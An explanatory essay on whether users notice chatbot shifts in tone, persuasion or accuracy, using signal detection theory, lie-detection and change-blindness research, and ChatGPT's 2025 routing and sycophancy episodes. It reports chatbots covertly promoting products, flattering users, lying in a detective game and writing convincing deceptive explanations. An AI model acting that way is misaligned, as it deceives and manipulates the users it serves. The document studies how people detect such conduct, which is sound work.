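# What users can notice when a chatbot's tone, persuasiveness or accuracy changes during a conversation

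## Kinds of change, and how noticing is measured

During a conversation, a chatbot may become warmer or colder, begin to favour a product or an opinion, or make more mistakes. A change of this sort in tone, persuasiveness or accuracy is a *shift*. How well ordinary users notice shifts is largely a question for psychology. It matters in practice because a product or rule that relies on users to catch bad shifts works only to the extent that they notice them.

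Suppose a man planning his first vegetable garden asks a chatbot for help. The early replies are short and dry, and one warns him that frost kills tomatoes and that his should stay indoors until the middle of May where he lives. Half an hour later the replies are gushing, and one calls his idea of planting mint among everything else "an inspired choice", although mint spreads and will crowd out the other plants. He asks about soil, then slugs, then watering, and each answer ends up recommending the same brand of raised-bed kit. Finally he asks for a planting calendar and gets a tidy one that has the tomatoes going outside in the first week of April.

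All the evidence for the change of tone is on his screen. He can scroll up and compare, and his only difficulty is deciding how much warmth is too much. The promotion of the kit is harder to notice because any one of those recommendations could be honest advice. The evidence is in the repetition and in the products the chatbot never mentioned, which he cannot see. In a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), chatbots instructed to promote certain books did much of their promoting by describing the other books without enthusiasm. The incorrect calendar looks exactly like a correct one, so to catch the error he has to remember the earlier answer about May or know something about tomatoes.

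### Why a chatbot changes partway through

One cause is that, for each new reply, the software gives the model the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own earlier answers. An early guess or burst of praise can therefore make similar replies more likely later, and accuracy can also suffer in long conversations. The model also receives the user's earlier messages, and its replies tend to adapt to the user's opinions and mood. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a study of how people perceive manipulative chatbot replies, that small nudges can build up in this way over many turns.

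Other causes lie outside the conversation. The provider may replace the model without changing how the page looks (a *model swap*), and some providers do this deliberately when the conversation turns to a sensitive subject. The provider may also edit the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A business that builds its service on a model (a *deployer*) may give the chatbot a *hidden aim*, which is a goal the user isn't told about, such as selling a product. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbot had a hidden aim in some conversations and none in others, and in some it could draw on the user's personal profile.

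A chatbot that has a hidden aim from the first message may never shift, so the user has no earlier behavior to compare with and can notice only that its advice leans one way. When a chatbot does change, users usually can't tell why from the text. Its tone could become colder because a different model was swapped in, because its instructions were edited, or because the user's own messages were curt.

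*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts or the situation warrant. Shi and colleagues distinguish agreement with the user's beliefs regardless of accuracy from exaggerated praise. They attribute sycophancy partly to training, because developers commonly tune models on human ratings, and a system that learns to reward whatever raters perceive as helpful can end up rewarding flattery. Sycophancy can involve more than one kind of shift. Praise for the mint is a change in tone, but it is also bad advice for a gardener who believes it.

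### Noticing, identification and resistance

*Noticing* means reporting that something has changed or is biased, even if one can't say what. *Identification* means correctly saying what changed or what the chatbot is promoting. *Resistance* means not being influenced. The gardener might feel that the conversation has become odd without connecting this to the kit. He might spot the promotion and buy the kit anyway. He might also notice nothing but not buy the kit because he can't afford raised beds.

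Salvi and colleagues measured noticing, identification and resistance separately. Their 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books, each chose a book from a catalogue in which the researchers had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when it only listed the sponsored books first. Only 22.3% of the people it tried to persuade said afterwards that they had perceived any bias. Those who did could usually identify its direction, since on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Resistance is hard to judge from one person's choice, because roughly a quarter of people would have picked a sponsored book without any persuasion, and nobody can tell which of the 61.2% they were.

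People who notice manipulation do not always resist it. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and interviewed them about each pair. Most resisted what they recognised as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour.

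Software that flags manipulative language in a transcript is a poor guide to whether the user's opinion changed. Shen and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, then compared the change with scores from existing automated methods for judging manipulation and persuasion. Nearly all the correlations were close to zero, and the strongest was 0.14. Researchers therefore have to measure users' resistance to persuasion separately.

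Recognising that a conversation partner is an AI is different from noticing its tone. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents among human teammates in text-based group tasks. The 786 participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the humans as AI, a difference too small to distinguish from guessing. But they did notice differences in tone. On a seven-point scale for supportiveness, they rated agents built to be supportive at 5.77 and agents built to be contrarian at 4.47. People can therefore notice tone without knowing whether they are talking to an AI, although these ratings compare different partners and don't test whether people notice a change in one partner's tone.

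People can tell a model's replies from a human's in some settings. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports that interrogators in a Turing test, who were told to do this, succeeded at a rate above chance. That instruction may explain why they did better than people in other settings, but the tasks and models also differed. Someone who opens a chatbot app already knows that the replies come from a model, but still has to work out whether the chatbot has changed.

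### Signal detection: ability and readiness to complain

Two equally perceptive people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the chatbot changed, because one of them may want more evidence before reporting a change. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studies of perception, separates how well people can detect a change from how much evidence they need before they report one.

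The theory treats the impression that something has changed as a quantity that varies. Real shifts tend to leave a stronger impression, but unchanged conversations sometimes leave one too, because attention wanders and normal replies differ from one another. A person reports a shift when the impression passes some threshold. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of real shifts that people report, and the *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of unchanged cases in which they report one anyway. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, a tutorial for psychologists, a hit rate on its own mixes ability with willingness. Anyone can reach 100% by reporting a shift every time. Using both rates gives two cleaner measures:

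d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1. In a spreadsheet, the function is NORM.S.INV.

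*Sensitivity*, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions left by changed and unchanged cases. At 0, people cannot tell them apart. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence people want before they report a shift. It is 0 for people with no bias either way, positive for those reluctant to report a shift, and negative for those quick to report one.

Suppose one group of users reports 60% of real shifts and also reports a shift in 40% of unchanged conversations. Then z(H) is 0.253 and z(F) is −0.253, which gives a d′ of about 0.51 and a c of 0. Another group reports only 22% of real shifts, with false alarms in 10% of unchanged conversations. Its z(H) is −0.772 and its z(F) is −1.282, so d′ is again about 0.51, but c is about 1.03. The two groups are equally able to detect shifts, but the second is less willing to report them. Comparing hit rates alone would make the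 first group look nearly three times as observant. Percentage correct is also misleading, though less so, because the groups would score 60% and 56% with equal numbers of changed and unchanged conversations.

If a company urged the quieter group to speak up, those users would move towards the other group's figures, with many more real shifts reported and four times as many false alarms. Catching more shifts without more false alarms requires a higher d′. Training can raise d′, at least for judging pictures. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after a session that showed them 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. That mixture might have taught them only to call more images AI-generated, but c moved by just 0.12 in that direction, which was not statistically significant.

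The value of d′ depends on the change being tested as well as on the people, since a blatant shift is easier to tell from no shift than a subtle one is. The zero point of c also varies with the material. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding whether to act, warns against comparing criteria across tests built from different examples, and the same warning applies to experiments on users. Stanislaw and Todorov add that d′ is free of bias only if the impressions from changed and unchanged cases both follow bell curves of equal spread. Researchers can test that assumption with ratings of certainty but not with yes-or-no answers.

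### Unchanged controls and the wording of the question

If 22% of users report a change when researchers swap the model halfway through a conversation, and 22% also report one when nothing has changed, d′ is zero and the reports carry no information. A study without an unchanged control condition cannot measure F, the false-alarm rate, so it cannot show that people detect anything. The control conversations should come from a *frozen model*, a version known not to have changed, and should match the others in length and subject, since people may grow irritable in any long conversation.

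The shopping experiment almost has such a control. Of the people whose chatbot listed sponsored books first but didn't actively persuade, 10.7% reported bias. Comparing this with the 22.3% in the persuasion condition gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about 1.0, almost the same as for the quieter group in the worked example. However, every condition contained some promotion, so some of the 10.7% may have been right. The calculation therefore shows how well people distinguished active persuasion from placement alone, but it can't show how well they would distinguish persuasion from neutral advice.

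Research on vision offers a cleaner design. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) studied how people miss an unexpected object while busy with another task. Afterwards they asked everyone, including people who had not been shown an unexpected object, whether they had noticed anything unusual. In one experiment, 71% of those shown the object said yes, as did about 7% of those who weren't.

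| What people had to tell apart | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented group, ready to complain | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Invented group, slow to complain | 22% | 10% | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Chatbot persuasion from placement only (Salvi and colleagues) | 22.3% | 10.7% | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| AI from human teammates (Yan and colleagues) | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Unexpected object from none (Nartker and colleagues) | 71% | 7.3% | 2.0 | 0.45 |

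The wording of the question can also affect the results. Asking "Did you notice any bias?" suggests that there may have been some. Clare (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, found that people seldom assess whether others are truthful unless something prompts them to. A survey question is such a prompt, so people's suspicion may have started with the survey rather than the conversation. Asking a control group the same question helps, because extra readiness to say yes raises both H and F. But people who search their memory after being asked may find real evidence that they would never have used while chatting, so d′ can still overstate how often users would have stopped and objected on their own.

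People can also under-report what they notice. In another experiment, Nartker and colleagues asked people who had denied noticing anything which side the object had appeared on. These people answered correctly 63.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of them had evidently formed a faint impression of the object, and the researchers suggest they may have said "no" because they doubted what they saw or feared looking inattentive.

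Experimenters have partial remedies. Shi and colleagues did not mention manipulation in their recruitment advertisement, and Shen and colleagues put distractor questions at the start of the study. An open question such as "what was the conversation like?", asked before any mention of bias, shows who brings it up unprompted. Asking people to pick the changed conversation out of a pair largely removes the effect of each person's criterion for reporting a change, but outside a laboratory, users have no unchanged version to compare.

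Asking people whether they noticed a change puts them on the alert, so their later answers no longer measure unprompted noticing. Many studies therefore take one answer from each person and pool the answers as if they came from a single observer. Pooling tends to make people look less sensitive than they are, because they differ in how readily they report a change. If their thresholds for reporting vary with a standard deviation of 1, a pooled d′ of 0.51 corresponds to individuals with a d′ of about 0.72.

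## How well people detect lies and changes in a conversation partner

### Lies between strangers

The largest body of evidence on how well people notice that a conversation partner is misleading them comes from research on lying. In a typical experiment, volunteers tell truths and lies, often on video, and other volunteers judge whether each statement is true, without training or equipment. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with a total of 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

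Judges correctly identified 47% of lies (the hit rate) and mistook 39% of truths for lies (the false alarm rate). Bond and DePaulo put the mean d′, which measures the ability to tell lies from truths, at 0.24. The criterion c works out at just under 0.2, so the average judge was slightly reluctant to call a statement a lie. Groups of judges differed more in this reluctance than in that ability, and groups that caught more lies also tended to doubt more truths. Fewer than one group in seven scored above 60% for accuracy, and the best group scored 73%.

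These were quick judgments about strangers, and the typical statement lasted 52 seconds. A chatbot user can talk for an hour and ask questions, but taking part in the conversation doesn't seem to help much by itself. Eleven experiments directly compared people who talked with the possible liar and people who only watched, and those who talked did not judge significantly better.

### Belief as the default

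Judges in these experiments know that some of the statements are lies. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people in ordinary conversation do not consider that possibility and believe what others tell them until something triggers suspicion. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and third-party warnings among the triggers. A chatbot's hidden aim can therefore make a user suspicious only if the user discovers it or its effects become noticeable.

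Levine (2014) regards people's default of believing others as useful, because most communication is honest. Suppose one statement in 20 is a lie, and people judge 1,000 statements with the hit and false alarm rates of Bond and DePaulo's judges. They would catch about 24 of the 50 lies and wrongly doubt about 370 of the 950 truths. That is about 400 mistakes, compared with 50 for someone who believed every statement.

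People's default of believing others is also hard to shift. In Levine's first experiment on the subject, with Steven McCornack, even people made highly suspicious by the researchers still leaned towards belief. Research reviewed in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* links general trust to a stronger tendency to believe, but not to accuracy in spotting lies. Telling users to be more suspicious of a chatbot would probably make them doubt more of what it says without making them much better at telling true statements from false ones.

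Some researchers dispute that belief is a separate default state. Under the adaptive lie detector account, people judge both "lie" and "truth" by the same process, weighing the information they have by how telling they think it is. Levine and Street (2024) compare the two accounts in *Lie–truth judgments* and find that they make many of the same predictions about behaviour. Under both accounts, a user has little to go on when a false answer looks like a true one.

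### How people catch lies in everyday life

Critics of the 54% figure usually object that laboratory lies don't matter to anyone, whereas a person lying about an affair or a theft has more to fear and might give more away. In 20 experiments that varied how much senders wanted to be believed, Bond and DePaulo found that motivated senders' lies were a little easier to tell from their truths. But across the whole literature, accuracy was about the same with and without motivation. Motivated senders mainly looked less honest, whether they were lying or not. These findings don't fully answer the objection, because no laboratory incentive matches the threat of prison. But Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, points out that people who raise the objection often reason in a circle, treating the absence of telltale behaviour as proof that the stakes were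 too low.

A better objection is that laboratory studies leave out the evidence people normally use to detect lies. *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) describes a 2002 study in which Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected. The students had typically discovered the lie long after hearing it, from physical evidence, another person's report, a confession or a conflict with something they already knew.

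Sánchez and Masip's own results were less clear-cut. Of 26 students who described how they had caught a particular lie, 73% mentioned outside information, but 81% mentioned the liar's behaviour. When the same students said how they thought lies could be detected, all mentioned behaviour and only 19% mentioned outside information. Their experience had evidently not changed their beliefs much. Recollections like these leave out every lie that succeeded, and people who already know that someone lied may remember shifty behaviour they would not have noticed otherwise.

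People detect lies better when they know the situation. Social Science Space's *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (2015) reports Levine's account of a study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when they judged interviews about issues on their own campus. Structured methods, such as scoring a statement for detail or questioning someone strategically about evidence, can also bring accuracy to around 70%, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*.

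A user talking to a chatbot alone lacks most of this help. No one else who knows the chatbot is there to ask, and the chatbot may never admit to a lie. The business behind it may have a motive that the user can't see. The user has only their own knowledge and whatever they look up elsewhere. A seed packet might have shown the gardener that early April was too soon for his tomatoes, but he would first have needed a reason to check.

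### Missing a change of speaker

Noticing a change in a conversation partner requires comparing the partner now with the partner earlier, whereas detecting a lie means judging one statement. The closest human parallel may be a telephone experiment by Kimberly Fenn and colleagues, described in *Change deafness* (Jarrett, 2011). A young woman rang participants and began a twelve-question interview, supposedly about memories of smells. After the third question, another woman took over unannounced. At the end, a "supervisor" asked increasingly direct questions, finishing with whether the interviewer's voice had changed.

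Only 1 of 16 people in the first experiment and 1 of 24 in the second noticed that the interviewer had changed, and nobody mentioned it during the call. They still remembered something about the voices. When the researchers played one interviewer's voice alongside a stranger's, 74% picked the interviewer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

People were much more likely to report the change if they had been warned. When the researchers told 12 people that the voice might change, nine reported the change. A warning also makes people readier to say they noticed a change, but six of the nine could name the moment of the switch, so most were not just guessing. Even without a warning, 11 of 12 people noticed a bigger change, in which a man replaced the woman.

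Vitevitch (2003), in *Change Deafness*, added the no-change control group that such experiments need. He had 24 students repeat single words heard over headphones. After a one-minute break, half of them heard a different man. Seven of those 12 noticed the new voice, while none of the 12 who heard the same man throughout reported a change. Twelve people are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, and it could still be as high as about one in four. Even so, the comparison suggests that people who reported a change had really heard one.

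The students may have done better than Fenn's interviewees because a list of unconnected words gave them no meaning to follow. Vitevitch suggests that connected speech draws attention to what the speaker is saying and away from other features of the sound. He also describes a face-to-face version by Simons and Levin, in which a stranger asked someone for directions. Two men then carried a door between the pair, and a different stranger took the first one's place behind it and continued the conversation. The change was noticed by 33% of the people asked for directions.

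*Top-down effect of dialogue coherence on perceived speaker identity* describes listeners as generally very good at telling from voices when the speaker has changed, and Fenn's forewarned group fits that description. People can detect many changes of partner when they listen for them, but someone busy answering questions has little reason to do so, and a chatbot user trying to solve a problem is in much the same position.

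### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also overlook a mismatch between what they said and what someone later attributes to them. In the original *choice blindness* experiment, Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. People objected to only 13% of the swaps. In many of the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. A chatbot would create a similar mismatch if it began a reply with "since you preferred the raised beds" to a user who had chosen to dig.

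Detection rates vary widely in later experiments. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a computerised version with 32 people in Singapore, who objected to 16.9% of swaps at the time and never objected to an unswapped photograph. Another 12 participants mentioned the swaps only when the researchers later asked about problems with the task. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers altered ratings that participants had given. Participants detected 35% of the first alterations and 47% of the third, so repeated exposure seems to help.

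*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that people in choice-blindness experiments fail to notice when their choices are swapped. Each of the 41 participants chose the more beautiful of two photographs 30 times. In eight of those trials, the computer then displayed the rejected photograph for five seconds and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked everyone to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs and picked about 3% of the unswapped ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.7.

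Ten participants never objected when the picture they had chosen was swapped for another, yet they later identified on average 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants thought they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils widened when a swapped picture appeared, even when they said nothing. This suggests that many registered the mismatch at the time, rather than working it out afterwards by comparing the picture they remembered explaining with the one they liked better.

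A count of objections alone would have missed that these ten people noticed something. Complaints about a chatbot could undercount in the same way, since a user who receives an odd reply may decide that they phrased the question badly. Similarly, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that indirect measures suggest people may register lies without being aware of it, and that people have a reason to keep quiet because a mistaken accusation can damage the accuser's reputation.

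Repetition and certainty were the main factors that raised reporting in these experiments. Grassi and colleagues' participants objected more often as the swaps accumulated and when they had felt sure of their choice. Neither the chance of winning a voucher nor a larger gap between the two photographs' beauty ratings made a clear difference. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people caught 19% of the manipulations immediately and 61% in total. Warnings led them to notice earlier but did not increase the total.

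### Lies told by language models

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell which of two chatbots is lying. Visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective game with scenarios such as a hacked email account. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed one to answer truthfully and allowed the other to lie when it suited its purpose. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off.

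Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 completed sessions, or 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%. This gives a d′ of about 0.24, using the formula for a choice between two candidates (√2 times z of the proportion correct). That matches Bond and DePaulo's average for detecting human liars, although with 415 sessions the true value could be between about 0.07 and 0.41. Asking more questions didn't clearly help, since players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time.

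The deceptive chatbot's replies did contain clues that players could see. It asked the player a question about three times as often as the truthful one did, and 30% of its replies contained a hedge such as "perhaps", compared with 17%. A simple statistical classifier using the chatbots' question marks, hedges, ellipses and word counts identified the liar in 75.6% of sessions. Even choosing whichever suspect used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time. Comparing the players with the classifier is a little unfair, because the classifier learned from hundreds of sessions with known answers and most players had no such training.

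Players mostly looked for contradictions in the facts instead. In 65% of sessions they asked both suspects much the same questions, which made no significant difference to their success. In 37% they accused a suspect outright, and those players were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. The gap could be due to chance, or confused players may have been more likely to make accusations. It gives no reason to think that asking a chatbot whether it is lying will help.

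Candussio and colleagues report no confidence ratings, so their results don't show whether players knew when they were guessing. The game also had no control condition with two honest chatbots, so it is unknown how often players would have accused an innocent suspect in such a pair. Every player knew that exactly one suspect might lie, but ordinary users get no such warning, so the truth default should make them less alert than the players were.

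The traces may not carry over to other chatbots either. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined deliberately misleading written arguments and separated whether writers believed what they wrote from whether it was factually correct. The supposed linguistic signs of lying then disappeared, and models that had detected deception well in other collections of text performed near chance. The hedging and the questions could be habits of one model playing one kind of game, and a newer model, or one with different instructions, might deceive without them.

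In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated how far they believed true and false news headlines before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Some saw only the verdict, for comparison, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. The deceptive explanations argued that a true headline was false, or the reverse. Although GPT-3 is now many generations old, its deceptive explanations were more convincing than its honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation. The experiment measured whether people resisted the deception, not whether they noticed it.

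### What a text chat leaves out

Chatbot users have no face or voice to judge in a text chat, and a pause before a reply reflects the length of the answer and the load on the servers more than doubt. The lack of a face and voice matters less for detecting lies than one might expect. Bond and DePaulo found that people who read transcripts distinguished lies from truths about as well as people who heard or watched the speaker. People who saw silent video did worst, with 50.5% accuracy.

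This is because most of the missing cues were of little use for detecting lies to begin with. For each cue, Levine lists the average difference between liars and truth-tellers, in standard deviations, taken from an earlier analysis of the research. The third column below shows the highest accuracy anyone could reach from that cue alone, calculated from this difference. The calculation assumes that the cue follows bell curves of equal spread for liars and truth-tellers, and that lies and truths are equally common.

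| Sign of lying | Difference (Levine) | Best possible accuracy | Available in a text chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer details | 0.30 | 56% | Yes |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.30 | 56% | In the wording only |
| Tense voice | 0.26 | 55% | No |
| Higher pitch | 0.21 | 54% | No |
| Slower to respond | 0.02 | 50% | Not reliably |
| Silent pauses | 0.01 | 50% | No |
| Eye contact | 0.01 | 50% | No |

The two strongest signs of lying can still be seen, at least partly, in text. But they come from research on human liars, and a language model can invent any amount of detail. People are also unsure which verbal cues to look for. In *I Told You So!*, participants as a group correctly identified only two of ten verbal cues that help distinguish lies from truths.

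People are slightly better at telling lies from truth when they have seen or heard the sender before. In direct comparisons, judges with this experience were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those without it. Familiarity also made people more inclined to believe the sender. Chatbot users have the advantage of being able to reread the conversation instead of relying on memory.

The lack of a voice in text chat matters more for noticing a change of partner. In Fenn's experiment, nearly everyone noticed without being warned when a woman's voice changed to a man's. After a model swap in a text chat, users can notice differences only in the writing.

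## Sudden changes of tone: noticing that a different model is answering

Most of the evidence that people notice a model swap comes from complaints, not experiments. The best-known complaints are about OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In September 2025, ChatGPT began passing single messages to another model and then returning to the first, which put its users in a situation close to Fenn's telephone experiment.

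### Another model for sensitive messages

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT, but it let paying customers go back to an older model, GPT-4o, after many of them protested. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower "reasoning" model, whichever model the user had picked. The software that decides which model answers a message is called a *router*.

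Users have complained that the chatbot's voice changed partway through a conversation. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes emotional and creative conversations in which the replies became more filtered and less spontaneous. A note on the reply showed that GPT-5 had written it, though the menu still showed GPT-4o. In another post on the forum, *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a long-term user who had relied on GPT-4o for emotional support reports the same mismatch. Neither post makes clear whether the writer first noticed the change in tone or the model's name.

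Other users looked at technical data. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) dates the discovery to 27 September, when someone posted on X that data accompanying the replies showed a hidden switch. Lex then examined 48 exchanges and found that some replies came from a model internally named "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. The chosen model answered the request "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered a warmer version that praised the chatbot and addressed it by a pet name. One pair of messages from one aggrieved user can't establish what triggered the router, but the internal name is good evidence that a different model answered.

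Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. Turley wrote that OpenAI was testing a system that might switch models mid-chat when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a category broader than acute distress. The switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, users got no notification. Nield adds in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the routing off.

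The routing began sometime after 2 September, so users exposed it within 25 days, and possibly within hours.

ChatGPT has also changed models for reasons unrelated to emotion. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* describes a weekly limit of 3,000 messages, after which ChatGPT switched to a smaller model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company handles suspected hacking by routing high-risk requests to a model with weaker hacking skills.

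### The flattering update of April 2025

Five months earlier, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o without changing its name. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected users to find the change subtle. Many users found the new version outrageously flattering, and some found it unusable, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users.

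OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirmed that the model had changed. By Sunday, the company had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It edited the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

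OpenAI had missed two earlier chances to catch the problem. Before the release, it gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each new model, had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over theirs and went ahead. The users' ratings and habits showed whether they liked the replies, not whether they noticed a change. A user who noticed the extra praise might well have enjoyed it, a possibility that researchers have examined more directly in experiments on sycophancy.

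A model can also do well in a trial and then cause a public outcry because many more people use it after release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in 10,000 of them had complained, there would have been 50,000 complaints, while a trial with a few thousand people might have produced none.

### The replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes how complaints about a colder, more robotic chatbot filled user forums within hours. One person received a single sentence where they were used to a cheerful paragraph. Others complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o.

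OpenAI had announced the new model on a live stream, so these users didn't have to notice the change themselves. Their complaints show which differences mattered to them, but knowing about the replacement could have led them to imagine differences or to blame GPT-5 for an ordinary bad reply.

*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) explains that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models of varying ability, with a router choosing between them. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the router had been out of order for part of the previous day, and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. People who called GPT-5 stupid on its first day, before the fault was announced, may therefore have been reacting to it, although some would probably have called it stupid anyway. In the same update, reproduced by Willison, Altman promised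 to make it clearer which model was answering and to let subscribers keep GPT-4o.

### What complaints leave out

Complaints cannot show what share of users notice a change of model, because nobody counted the people who experienced the same change and noticed nothing. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted posts from Keep4o, a campaign against the removal of GPT-4o, by theme. The study's percentages imply a total of about 57,400 posts. Even if every post came from a different person, the posters would be fewer than one in 12,000 of the 700 million weekly users reported in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Only about 30% of the posts dealt with experiences of the model or with trust in OpenAI. Users who did not post might have missed the change, noticed it and not cared, or never used GPT-4o much.

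Complaints also don't show how often users raise false alarms. Some users probably reported that ChatGPT had switched models on days when it hadn't, and no one has compared the number of mistaken reports with the number of correct ones.

Many of the people who complained knew the old model very well. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and built their working methods around its replies. This gave them a detailed memory of how it normally wrote, which an occasional user wouldn't have. But they also had the most to lose, so they may have been readier to complain. Their posts don't show whether they were better at noticing a change (high sensitivity, or d′, in signal detection) or more willing to report one (a low criterion).

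A small experiment offers weak evidence that experience with AI helps users notice a different model. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026), 19 people had short conversations with a robot that ran three versions of the same model, the largest more than seven times the size of the smallest. They showed no significant overall preference for the largest in intelligence, naturalness, enjoyment or humour. How they ranked its intelligence was related to their familiarity with AI, which may mean that experienced users were better at detecting the difference.

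### Blind comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5

Complaints about tone deserve less weight if people can tell two models apart only when they know which is which. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of models, ran a double-blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 soon after GPT-5 appeared. Its 490 paid evaluators wrote personal messages, for example to vent or ask for advice, and received replies from both models, labeled A and B. Over 850 conversations, they preferred GPT-4o in 48% and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties.

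This preference isn't clear, although Surge AI says it is. If we leave out the ties and treat the conversations as independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The ratings of particular qualities are more informative. Evaluators marked GPT-4o as too sycophantic in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. They marked both models as robotic more than half the time, but GPT-4o clearly less often. The evaluators didn't know which model they were reading, yet they noticed much the same differences as the users who had complained.

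VentureBeat describes an informal website test in which visitors chose between unlabelled replies from the two models. A slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. The anonymous developer had told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which".

That remark is more relevant to noticing than the votes are, because people can split evenly over which of two models they prefer and still tell them apart every time, as they can with tea and coffee. Neither test required people to identify the models, so neither gives a d′. Both also showed the two replies side by side, a comparison users can't make in a single conversation.

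Users may also notice a real change but describe it wrongly. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They sent identical scripted messages on topics such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness to GPT-4o and two later models, collecting 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores were nearly the same (8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini). The score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had mistaken a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy.

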